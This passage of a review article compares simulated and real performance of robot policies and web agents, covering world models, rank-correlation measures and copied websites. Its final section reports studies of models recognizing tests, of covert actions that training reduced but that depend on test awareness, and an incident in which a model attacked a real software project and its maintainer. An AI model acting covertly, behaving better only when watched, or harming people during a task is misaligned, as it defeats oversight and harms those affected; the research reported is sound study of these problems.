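|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
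| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

On the pendulum, the method improved accuracy where the motion is most sensitive, in exchange for some accuracy elsewhere. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, however, because it could sample new transitions from the difficult regions, while the ordinary fit had only the biased initial data.

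In a second, fairer experiment, both methods collected their own data over a million steps, the ordinary one with a policy that sought reward. New policies then trained entirely inside the finished simulators, with no pessimism. Policies trained in the policy-aware simulators came close to the best possible result on all four tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart, while those trained in the ordinary simulators failed on three.

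The "real" system in these tests was itself a MuJoCo simulation, and the tasks were simple. On a physical arm taking 20 actions per second, a million steps would last about 14 hours. For much of that time, the method would steer the arm toward the situations its simulator predicts least accurately, which could well include hard contacts and joint limits.

### Predicting the reward instead

For some decisions, an agent doesn't need a simulator. Agents that do machine-learning engineering write many candidate programs, run each one, and build on the best. A run can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to predict how two programs would perform, then run only the one likely to do better. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proposes a *world reward model*, which learns from past runs to pick the better program without predicting what happens during a run.

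The paper's main argument is that a predicted run contains no new evidence. The language model computes the prediction from the task and the code, which the agent already has, so a choice based on the prediction can't beat the best possible choice based on the task and code directly. This argument applies to ideal decision rules, and a real network may still choose better after reasoning about the run, so experiments are needed to find out which approach works better in practice.

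Simulating the run can also mislead systematically. Suppose each log contains one entry for success and ten irrelevant progress entries. Program A succeeds 80% of the time, and its progress entries are positive 10% of the time. Program B succeeds 30% of the time, and its progress entries are positive 90% of the time. A crude model that fits a single positive rate to each program's whole log estimates 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so it always ranks B higher even though A succeeds more often.

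ForeCritic, the paper's world reward model, is a nine-billion-parameter language model further trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known test scores. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training and 53–62% for general-purpose language models. Its accuracy was 71.5% on the 501 pairs in which neither program had appeared in its training. All of these test pairs came from 26 tasks that were also in its training. On 91 pairs from a separate set of ten tasks, it was right 70.3% of the time, compared with 63.7% for a general-purpose model, but the difference was not significant in a sample that small.

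The paper also put ForeCritic inside three existing agents and ran each once on the ten tasks.

| Agent | Mean score, original | Mean score, ForeCritic | Mean time, original | Mean time, ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.599 | 3,164 s | 725 s |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.609 | 3,711 s | 497 s |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.607 | 4,111 s | 884 s |

A world reward model doesn't predict transitions, so it can't get them wrong, but a search can still exploit errors in its learned reward. When ForeCritic's judgements replaced every run before the final program's in AIDE and ML-Master, average scores barely changed. A weaker selector, which was right on 56% of pairs, lowered the scores of all three agents. The method also needs thousands of real outcomes to learn from. Programs produce their own test scores, but a robot's developer would have to run and measure thousands of physical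 trials.

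## Do simulated test scores predict how robots perform in reality?

Robot developers also need physical trials to grade finished policies. A fair comparison of several policies can take hundreds of runs, and someone has to reset the objects after each one, so developers would like to run most of these tests in simulation. Testing doesn't train a policy to exploit simulator errors, but those errors may still favour one policy over another. To check for this, researchers run the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and on a real robot, then compare the scores.

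### Copying the scene or generating a video

Many of the policies in these tests are *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot commands. Most were trained on recordings of people steering real robots, so the simulator has to produce images that resemble the ones in those recordings, as well as simulate realistic object motion.

In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) build a simulated copy of a real workspace from phone scans of the robot, the table and the objects. *Gaussian splatting* turns the scans into clouds of coloured, translucent blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. Phones record colours differently from the robot's cameras, so the team fits a formula to make the colours match. To simulate a soft toy, they film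 a person handling it, model it as small masses joined by springs, and adjust the springs until the simulated toy moves like the filmed one. The policy then steers the simulated robot from the drawn images. In the matching real trials, an overlay on the live camera picture shows the operator where to put each object.

A video world model is a network that takes a photograph of the scene and the policy's first commands, generates the next few frames, feeds them to the policy, and repeats. It needs no scan or physics engine. It also keeps no record of where the objects are, so a person or another model has to judge from the video whether the robot succeeded.

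### Correlation and rank violation

Researchers usually report two measures of agreement. Pearson's r, which Kadian and colleagues used for their navigation robots, measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. *Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it looks at all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference in real scores. It then averages these differences:

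MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| · 1[(yᵢ < yⱼ) ≠ (xᵢ < xⱼ)]

N is the number of policies, x is a real score and y is a simulated score. The last factor is 1 if the real and simulated scores rank the policies in different orders and 0 if the orders agree.

Suppose four policies succeed in 80%, 60%, 50% and 10% of real trials, and in 60%, 30%, 40% and 5% of simulated ones. The simulator reverses the order of the middle two, whose real scores differ by 10 percentage points. Those two policies each contribute 0.1 and the other two contribute 0, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0.2/4 = 0.05. If the simulator reversed the whole ranking, the MMRV would be 0.575. Pearson's r is 0.94. The simulator also underestimates every policy's success rate, by 5 to 30 percentage points, which neither measure captures.

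A simulator can also have a low MMRV because its success rates are consistently low, which leaves few pairs of policies to put in the wrong order. This happened with the general-purpose simulator IsaacLab when Zhang and colleagues tested policies that thread a rope through a clip. IsaacLab had an MMRV of 0.27 and an r of only 0.24. A version of their own simulator without the colour correction had a worse MMRV, 0.34, but a much better r, 0.71.

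### From green screens to reconstructed scenes

MMRV comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 project which showed that a carefully matched simulator could rank policies for real robots. SIMPLER used a picture of the real scene as the background, a green-screen method that doesn't work well for a camera on the robot's wrist, because its view of the background keeps changing. SIMPLER's success also hasn't carried over to every new setup. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) cites a later study in which SIMPLER's ranking of five policies agreed only weakly with their ranking in 1,115 real trials.

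Wrist cameras caused no such trouble in Zhang and colleagues' reconstructions. They tested four kinds of policy on packing a plush sloth into a box, threading the rope, and pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. They ran several versions of each policy, saved at different stages of training, and started each version from 16 to 27 positions per task. People judged the real trials, while the simulated ones were scored by fixed rules based on the objects' exact positions. Pearson's r between real and simulated results was 0.94 for the sloth, 0.90 for the rope and 0.92 for the block.

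They also removed parts of the simulator to see which ones mattered. Without the colour correction, r for the block fell to 0.53, because the policies saw and pushed the block differently. Giving the block the wrong friction made almost no difference. Physics mattered more for the toy. Using one stiffness for the whole toy instead of a separate value for each spring lowered r to 0.69, compared with 0.81 without the colour correction.

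PolaRiS, from late 2025, also reconstructs scenes from scans. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system of the same name, which builds a simulated scene from a single video. They tested three policies on each of three hard tasks and five on each of four easier ones, with 25 runs per policy and task in each setting. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed every step. Pearson's r between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.91 for SimFoundry. For PolaRiS it averaged about 0.31, leaving out a task on which every policy failed. When the robot had to put a cup in a bowl, the policy with the lowest success rate in reality (68%) had the highest in PolaRiS (76%).

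That comparison is somewhat unfair to PolaRiS. Its developers found it crucial to train a policy briefly on simulated data first, so that the policy gets used to the simulator's images. Ranawaka and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted to grade existing policies unchanged. When they tried a policy with this training, it succeeded more often. But the training also means that the developer grades a slightly different policy from the one that will control the robot.

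### Grading inside a generated video

In 2025 Google's Gemini Robotics team tested its policies in a simulator built on Veo, the company's video generator. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did the same with eight publicly available policies and a smaller video model trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from one type of robot arm. Each test began with the first image of a trial from RoboArena, a leaderboard that compares policies using real trials in many environments. The video model then generated 30 seconds of what the robot would see. The 4,186 videos took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

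GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, judged the videos from one frame per second. It gave 5 points for success, 3 if the video broke down when the gripper touched the object (for example, if the object fell apart), and 2 for approaching the right object. With these scores, the correlation (r) between RoboWorld and the leaderboard was 0.989. It fell to 0.901 when GPT-4o could only choose between success and failure. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the two figures were 0.944 and 0.876.

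The judge, GPT-4o, made many mistakes. On about 100 videos that people also scored, its scores averaged about one point higher than theirs, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. Such mistakes seem common. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 vision-language judges of robot tasks, in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5.

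A poor judge can still produce a high correlation. Suppose it recognizes 77% of successes and 77% of failures, whichever policy it is watching. A policy with a true success rate s then gets a score of

0.77s + 0.23(1 − s) = 0.23 + 0.54s

Policies that really succeed 80% and 20% of the time would score 66% and 34%. The judge would shrink the difference by almost half but keep the order, and with enough trials r would stay close to 1. The ranking could change only if the judge mistakes failure for success more often with some policies than with others, perhaps with one that reaches confidently for objects and then fails to grip them.

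The video model may also be biased toward predicting success. Tu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) that robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so a network trained on them gets few examples of what happens when a grip fails. Hickok cites evidence that published world models often predict success for attempts that failed in reality. RoboWorld also takes the arm's position from the policy's own commands, so even if a real arm would have hit the table, the policy's sensor readings still show the arm where the policy sent it.

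Generated video can place a robot where a real test would be dangerous or impossible. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to show a nuclear facility, a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and five other settings. The policies' scores in these scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. But nobody ran the robots in such places. The result shows that the simulator ranks the policies almost the same way when the background changes, but the policies might rank differently in a real mine.

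### Scores that are too high or too low

Hickok's study used the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm made from about $120–150 of parts. Hickok built a simulated copy of one setup and fine-tuned four existing vision-language-action models on demonstrations recorded in it. In a fifth system, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote control code, and Galaxea 0.5, one of the four models, did the grasping. All five systems attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real table in a room that wasn't in the training data. A program scored the simulated runs, and the operator scored the real ones by the same rules.

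| Policy | Simulation | Real robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

The policies rank the same in simulation as in reality, so the MMRV is zero, but every policy did better in simulation. Hickok attributes much of the gap to a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in simulation. The robot easily knocked the real bin out of place, and a run failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of nine real ones. Many of the larger objects were also 10–30% smaller in simulation than in reality.

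In SimFoundry, the largest errors were underestimates of real performance. For the hard tasks, the policies had trained further on 50 real demonstrations per task. π0 stacked a bowl and a cup on a plate in all 25 real runs but in only 34% of simulated ones. Its successor, π0.5, put a marker away in a drawer in 60% of real runs and 20% of simulated ones. On the four easier tasks, the simulated scores were closer to the real ones and sometimes exceeded them. The average MMRV over all seven tasks was only 0.018.

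Ranawaka and colleagues blame small errors in the reconstructed scenes, which can put a policy in situations unlike those it trained on. These errors matter more in long tasks because the robot has to get every step right. If a robot completes each of four steps 88% of the time, it finishes the whole task 60% of the time. At 67% per step, it finishes only 20% of the time.

In the marker task, most of the trouble in simulation came from opening the drawer. When the drawer was already open at the start, π0.5's success rate rose from 20% to 76%, which suggests that it had opened the drawer in only about a quarter of the earlier runs. Starting partway through also raised the average r on the three hard tasks from 0.90 to 0.95, but this compares part of a task in simulation with the whole task in reality. The comparison may help a developer rank policies, but the closer match in success rates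 doesn't mean that the simulator became more accurate.

In both studies, policies also did better in the setting where they had been trained. This was the simulator for Hickok's policies and the real world for SimFoundry's, which did better in reality on the hard tasks.

### What a correlation of 0.9 is worth

Most of these correlations rest on very few policies. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert r to

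z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The 95% interval for z is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of policies, and converting its ends back gives an interval for r. With five policies and an r of 0.88, z is 1.38 and the margin is 1.39, so the interval for r runs from about 0 to 0.99. The method assumes the policies are a random sample from a larger population, which they aren't, so the intervals below are only a rough guide.

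| Test | Policies | r | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimFoundry, marker in drawer | 3 | 0.92 | none |
| SimFoundry, clearing a table | 5 | 0.81 | −0.25 to 0.99 |
| SimFoundry, cup in bowl | 5 | 0.91 | 0.12 to 0.99 |
| SO-101 Bench | 5 | 0.90 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| RoboWorld, GPT-4o as judge | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| RoboWorld, Gemini as judge | 8 | 0.944 | 0.71 to 0.99 |

The formula can't be used with three policies because it would divide by zero. Two unrelated sets of three scores would have an r of at least 0.91 about one time in seven. The results on SimFoundry's seven tasks support one another, since r was at least 0.81 on each, but the tasks all involve the same few policies. On real robots, π0.5 came first or joint first on every task, so a simulator that happened to suit π0.5 would have seemed accurate on all seven.

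Hickok reports a much narrower interval for SO-101 Bench, from 0.66 to 0.97. That interval estimates how much r would change if the same five policies repeated the test with other episodes, whereas the interval in the table estimates how much r might change with other policies. A developer who wants to grade a new policy needs the interval in the table.

Even the perfect ranking in SO-101 Bench was partly luck. On the real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 8 of 45 runs and MolmoAct2 in 7, so two more successes for MolmoAct2 would have reversed their order. Hickok therefore reports an interval of 0 to 0.169 for the MMRV.

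The choice of policies also affects r. Suppose a simulator's scores equal the real ones plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation σ, also in points, then on average

r ≈ σ / √(σ² + 10²)

The same simulator accuracy gives an r of about 0.95 for a mixture of good and bad policies (σ = 30), but about 0.45 for closely matched policies (σ = 5). In SimFoundry's fruit-serving task, for example, r was 0.96 across all five policies, whose real success rates ranged from 0% to 72%, but 0.5 among the three that succeeded less than 10% of the time.

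Developers often have to choose between closely matched policies, such as two versions of the same one, and a high r across a varied group is little evidence that a simulator can rank them correctly. A wrong choice matters less when the policies are so close, which is a reason to report MMRV as well. But such policies are also hard to tell apart in physical tests. With 25 runs and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 10 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 5 points.

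### Once developers use the simulator

All these correlations come from particular policies at a particular time, and they may not last if developers then use the simulator to improve their policies. The mildest such use is to choose among saved versions of one policy. In an encouraging example from Zhang and colleagues, a toy-packing policy did best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and in reality, so choosing by simulated score would have picked the right version.

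In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built EgoGym, a fast simulator with simple graphics and many different objects. Throughout development, they used it to find failures, to notice when further training was making a policy worse, and to set the threshold for closing the gripper. Their finished policy picked up objects in 80% of simulated attempts. On four kinds of real arm, it succeeded in 70–83% of attempts without retries. A version of π0.5 that other developers had made without EgoGym scored 21% in simulation and 25% in reality.

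So there is no sign that tuning against EgoGym inflated the new policy's score. But the comparison covers only two policies, one much stronger than the other, and r for two points is always 1 or −1. The optimizer's curse still applies in principle, because choosing versions by simulated score tends to favour those whose simulated scores are too high. With only a few choices among similar versions, the effect may be too small to notice.

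Training in the simulator is a much stronger test. Ranawaka and colleagues trained π0 and π0.5 on simulated demonstrations, on real ones, and on both, then tested all six policies in simulation and in reality. The table gives their success rates on two of the hard tasks.

| Policy and training data | Marker in drawer, simulation | Marker in drawer, real | Cup in bin, simulation | Cup in bin, real |
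|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 16% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| π0, real | 4% | 48% | 0% | 20% |
| π0, both | 40% | 80% | 36% | 76% |
| π0.5, simulated | 60% | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| π0.5, real | 20% | 60% | 4% | 48% |
| π0.5, both | 60% | 92% | 60% | 96% |

On the marker task, the π0.5 trained on simulated data scores 60% in the simulator, and the one trained on real data scores 20%. On the real robot, the scores are reversed. Across the six policies, the correlation (r) between simulated and real scores is 0.31 for the marker task and 0.66 for the cup task. It was above 0.9 for both tasks in the main experiment, where all three policies had trained on real demonstrations for the task being tested.

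The simulator still ranked π0.5 and π0 correctly when both were trained on the same kind of data. For each kind, π0.5 did better on both tasks, in simulation and in reality.

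## Do agents trained or tested in imitation software carry over to real software?

Software looks easier to simulate than a robot's surroundings because a website is already a program, and a second program that followed the same rules would behave identically, with no friction to estimate. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) expect a much smaller gap between simulation and reality than in robotics, provided the imitation reproduces the site's functions and the changes they cause. That is hard for an outsider copying, say, a hotel-booking site, who can see its pages but has to guess at its code and database.

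Developers imitate software in two ways. Some build an *executable copy*, a working website or application with its own pages, code and database. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, now do most of this building. Others use a language model in place of the software. When the agent being trained or tested calls a tool, for example to look up a customer, that model reads the call and makes up a reply.

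### One step in an executable copy

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a family of small models to operate a web browser. A user might ask one of them to book a hotel room in New York for 24–28 November. At each step, the model receives up to three recent screenshots, the page's address, and its earlier thoughts and actions. It writes a short thought (for example, that the calendar is open, so the next step is to pick the arrival date) and then one action, such as a click at (482, 314). The browser performs the click, the website's code runs, and a new screenshot shows the result.

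When an agent books a hotel on a copy of a booking site, its last click adds the booking to a database that the developers control. To score the run, they list every row that differs from the original database, and a language model judges whether those are the changes the task called for. They then reset the database for the next attempt. On a live site, they would have to judge the run from screenshots, and the hotel would receive a real booking.

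The click can also fail because the website itself is broken. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 websites that a language model had generated from short descriptions of shops, banks, schools and similar sites. The sites had an average of 12.4 defects each. Typical ones were a checkout link to a missing page, a price of "TBD", a product that cost $49 in the list and $59 on its own page, and an "Add to cart" button that nobody could click. Even an agent that made no mistakes could complete only 48.6% of the tasks, and on the rest it would earn the same score as an agent that did nothing.

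Simple checks, such as whether every link leads somewhere, raised the share of feasible tasks to only 53.2%. The share rose to 94.8% when Zhang and colleagues also had language models look for contradictions and missing steps, repaired the most damaging faults first and checked again. People's success rate on the tasks rose from 36.9% before the repairs to 91.4% after. The most common faults, such as a wrong value in a field, often did little harm to training. Missing buttons and forms were rarer but did the most damage when the researchers reintroduced these faults into repaired sites.

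Copies of real sites have similar faults. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 such copies, which 57 volunteers built with coding agents in about five months. In its pilot of 26 sites, 13 copies had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions. The coding agents often overlooked these problems, so people reviewed each site two or three times, for an hour or two each time.

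Chae and colleagues had a coding agent do all the copying, which took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 per site on average. It failed on 39 of 136 sites. When graduate students tested a sample of the finished copies, login worked 95% of the time and search 81%. The program that scored an agent's answer on a copied site was right in only 76% of cases, mostly because resetting the site could fill its database with different data from what the scorer was written for. Such an error gives the agent being scored the wrong reward even when the site works.

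### One step with an invented reply

Simia, a system that Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) present in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, uses a reasoning model in place of a database. In one example, an airline's service agent requests the details of a customer with the username nina_cho_7712. The simulating model has a list of the tools, the airline's policy, one example of a finished conversation and the history so far, but no customer records. After reasoning that the example contains no such lookup, it makes up a plausible reply with an email address, a home at 123 Main Street in New York, a date of birth, a credit card and regular membership.

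The reply has the right form, and the agent can't tell that the record doesn't exist, but the invented details can cause problems later. If the airline gives some members a free bag, the invented word "regular" determines what the agent should charge. If the agent looks the customer up again twenty messages later, the model has to copy the details from the conversation because they aren't stored anywhere else.

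When Li and colleagues use Simia for reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o4-mini both simulates the software's responses and judges at the end whether the agent completed the task. If it wrongly generates a message confirming a refund, it may then count that message as proof that the agent succeeded.

### What copies leave out

Even a copy without faults is simpler than the original. Many copies start with the user already logged in, including WebArena, a widely used set of executable test sites. When WebHarbor turned off WebArena's automatic login and gave the agents a username and password, the success rates of four small agents fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points. WebHarbor's own copies have logins, and about a third of its 3,518 tasks require one, but the copies replace interactive maps and live tickers with approximations or still images.

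Copies of websites also tend to lack pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and slow connections. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds its test sites with four language-model agents, one of which adds all three. The sites are still static files that need no outside service. Their content doesn't change from day to day, payments don't need a bank's approval, and other customers can't book the last room first.

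Yuan and colleagues argue that clean test sites make agents look more robust than they are. That is plausible, but their experiments don't measure it, because they did not compare agents' scores with and without pop-ups. When they removed the agent that adds disturbances and repairs faults, they counted how many tasks remained solvable.

Other people are the hardest part of real software use to reproduce. Awadallah and colleagues filled a copied inbox with the mail of an employee at a small IT firm, including project discussions and recurring coworkers, but those coworkers exist only as rows in a database. Their tests on live sites had no user available either. Whenever the agent stopped to ask a question, the test program sent the same prepared answer, which told the agent to continue without making anything up or taking an irreversible step.

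### From copies to live websites

Awadallah and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer. They copied four sites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub), trained a nine-billion-parameter model on recordings of successful runs in the copies, and tested it on the live originals. The tasks came from WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. For comparison, they trained a model only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. Training on the copies raised the success rate from 73.4% to 83.4%. The gain was 5 points on Allrecipes and between 10 and 14 points on each of the other three sites.

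The comparison model had less training data, so some of the gain may come from the extra data, whatever its source. The test was also fairly small. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so a ten-point gain across four sites is about 17 tasks. If each task counts as one trial, the standard error of the difference is around 4 points. A model trained on the full data, most of it from live sites, reached 89.8%.

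WebHarbor tested transfer to sites the agent had never practised on. It took a four-billion-parameter model that others had already trained to browse and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 2,288 tasks in 123 website copies. None of these copied a WebVoyager site. WebHarbor also tested the agent on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Most of those sites had copies in the training set, though with different tasks.

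Chae and colleagues trained two small models on successful runs in 97 copies of websites, excluding every site that appeared in their tests. The table compares each model's performance on live websites before and after this training.

| Training | Live test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-1.5's four copies | The same four sites | 73.4% | 83.4% |
| WebHarbor | WebVoyager | 60.2% | 81.2% |
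| WebHarbor | Online-Mind2Web | 47.0% | 70.4% |
| Chae and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Chae and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Online-Mind2Web | 11.4% | 24.5% |

The model that WebHarbor started from has also been trained on 2,102 tasks on live websites, with the same learning method. That version scored 74.1% on WebVoyager and 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, less than the version trained in copies of websites. This is a remarkable result if it holds up, but WebHarbor took the live-trained version's scores from another paper. Live sites change, and both benchmarks leave out runs that a site blocked, so the two agents may have faced somewhat different tests. A closer comparison uses 128 information-finding tasks on Online-Mind2Web that ran properly for all the agents. On these, training in copies raised the starting model's score by 15.1 points, compared with 23.4 in the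 table.

Tests on live sites also leave out some tasks. In WebHarbor's experiments, anti-bot systems blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and changes to the sites had made 22% of WebVoyager tasks obsolete. Chae and colleagues dropped 80 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks because the sites blocked agents. Awadallah and colleagues used a hosted browser service that sites block less often, and reran the blocked tasks without it. The scores therefore apply to sites that let agents in. Live benchmarks also mostly avoid purchases and account changes, so their scores are little evidence of how well agents handle them. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that ran properly for all of WebHarbor's agents, only 11 involved anything other than finding information.

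Zhang and colleagues trained a very small model, with fewer than ten million parameters, on their generated sites and tested it on three other benchmarks that run under controlled conditions, not on live sites. The model received each page's underlying structure as text instead of a screenshot.

| Benchmark | Trained on unrepaired sites | Trained on repaired sites | Repaired sites and detailed reward |
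|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (180 tasks) | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

The detailed reward gives credit for verified progress, such as putting the right item in a basket, as well as for finishing the task. Repairing the sites improved results on every benchmark, though the gain on WebArena was within the margin of error. These benchmarks are also imitations, so the results show only that the skills carry over from one set of artificial sites to others. It is still unknown whether the skills would work on a real shop's site, where pop-ups can get in the way.

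### Do copies rank agents as live sites do?

Developers also use imitation software to grade finished agents. WebHarbor compared four agents on the live WebVoyager sites and on copies of those sites.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% |

The four agents rank in the same order on the live sites and the copies, but the gaps between them differ. GPT-5.1 trailed Qwen3-VL-235B by more than 10 points on the live sites and by less than 2 on the copies. The team attributes the higher scores on the copies to the absence of blocked pages and outdated tasks, and these problems may have affected some agents more than others. The correlation between live and copy scores is 0.80, but with only four agents, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 1, using the same method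 as for the robot policies earlier.

WebHarbor's own test set ranks another pair of agents in the opposite order from the live benchmarks. On its 306 tasks, which are checked by a program, the starting model for WebHarbor's training passed 29.1%, and the version trained on live websites passed 19.7%. On both live benchmarks, training on live websites had raised the score by 14 to 20 points. A developer who had only WebHarbor's test would wrongly conclude that this training had damaged the agent.

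The difference in tasks is a likely explanation. Live benchmarks consist mostly of looking things up, while many of WebHarbor's tasks involve logging in, booking or changing an account. The live-trained version also did worse than the starting model on WebArena, which has many such tasks. Each test may accurately measure performance on its own tasks. But developers have almost no live scores to check a copy against for bookings and account changes, the tasks for which they most need copies.

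### Training on invented replies

Li and colleagues first used Simia to produce training examples. They gave GPT-5 and o4-mini about 5,000 recorded conversations from an airline and a shop, and had them write 90,000 new ones, including all the tool replies. They then trained other models to imitate the agent's side and tested them on τ²-bench, where the tools run as real code and a language model plays the customer. The scores below are averages over its airline and retail tasks.

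| Model | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.9% | 58.9% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7% | 40.1% | 42.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4o, which reached 54.2%. Adding the invented conversations to the recorded ones also helped, since Qwen3-8B reached only 35.7% when it trained on the 5,000 recordings alone. Reinforcement learning with o4-mini as both simulator and judge added 2 to 3 points on τ²-bench. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 42.6% to 49.6% on OfficeBench, a test of work across several office applications.

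This is good evidence that practice with invented replies transfers to tools that run as code. It doesn't show transfer to a working airline, because τ²-bench is also a small imitation and the recorded conversations closely resembled its tasks. Some of the benefit probably comes from imitating two stronger models. A student model can learn to call a tool and follow a refund policy from a conversation even if the customer's address is fictional.

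In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often such simulators are right. They executed 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments to obtain the true reply and the true state after each call. Seven language models then predicted both. The models were given the tool's source code and the complete state before the call, which is far more than Simia's simulator receives.

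The models predicted the resulting state correctly 99–100% of the time when a call changed nothing, because it only read data or failed, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy fell from 36–72%, depending on the model, for calls that made one change to at most 4% for calls that made five, where many models predicted no change at all. An order in a shop can require several changes, such as a new order record, lower stock and a smaller gift-card balance.

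This measure is harsh because one wrong field makes the whole state wrong, and some fields, such as a time taken from the computer's clock, are impossible to predict. The models also answered without extended reasoning in the main test. Still, an agent wouldn't notice many of the errors. Among calls with at least three changes, 50–64% of the failures from four of the models had the wrong state but exactly the right reply. The agent would see the correct confirmation and carry on, and the error would surface only if a later call read the missing record.

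Zhang and colleagues report a much higher figure, 97.1%, for how closely a language model reproduced the true state when it simulated every step of a web session. A simulator that never changed the database scored 71.5% on the same measure, because most steps, such as scrolling or opening a menu, leave the database unchanged.

Their own simulator combines the two approaches. Ordinary steps run as code. At marked points, such as submitting an order, a language model proposes a change to the database, and the program rejects any proposal that touches the wrong fields or breaks the site's rules. The simulator reached 96.3% while processing about a sixth as much text. Without the checks, the figure fell to 88.2%. The checks block many of the errors that Liu and colleagues found, but they can't catch a wrong change that obeys all the rules.

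### Agents that recognize a test

An agent can also tell from the differences between imitation and real software that it is being tested. It might notice a customer whose address is 123 Main Street, or a user who answers every question with the same sentence. This matters most when developers test an agent's conduct, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its permissions. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use, even if the imitation software works correctly.

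Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, while the human baseline was 0.92. Models recognized tests more easily in transcripts of agents using tools than in transcripts of chats.

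Recognizing a test when asked is different from suspecting one unprompted. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that, in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model wrote that it suspected a test. It probably suspected one at least that often, since a model can have a suspicion without writing it down.

Suspecting a test also appears to change how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. After training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Experiments that altered this reasoning showed that the models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of a test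 and more when they were unaware of one. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the institute's later replays of the scenario. In some replays, the institute told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the same model, when asked separately, often answered that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often and more often stated that they were being tested.

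The first result is a reason not to treat a model's answer about what it would do as a forecast. The model may not have believed what it was told, so the result doesn't show that it would attack whether or not it believed the target was real. The second result has at least two explanations. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may be better at spotting tests and behave well when they spot one.

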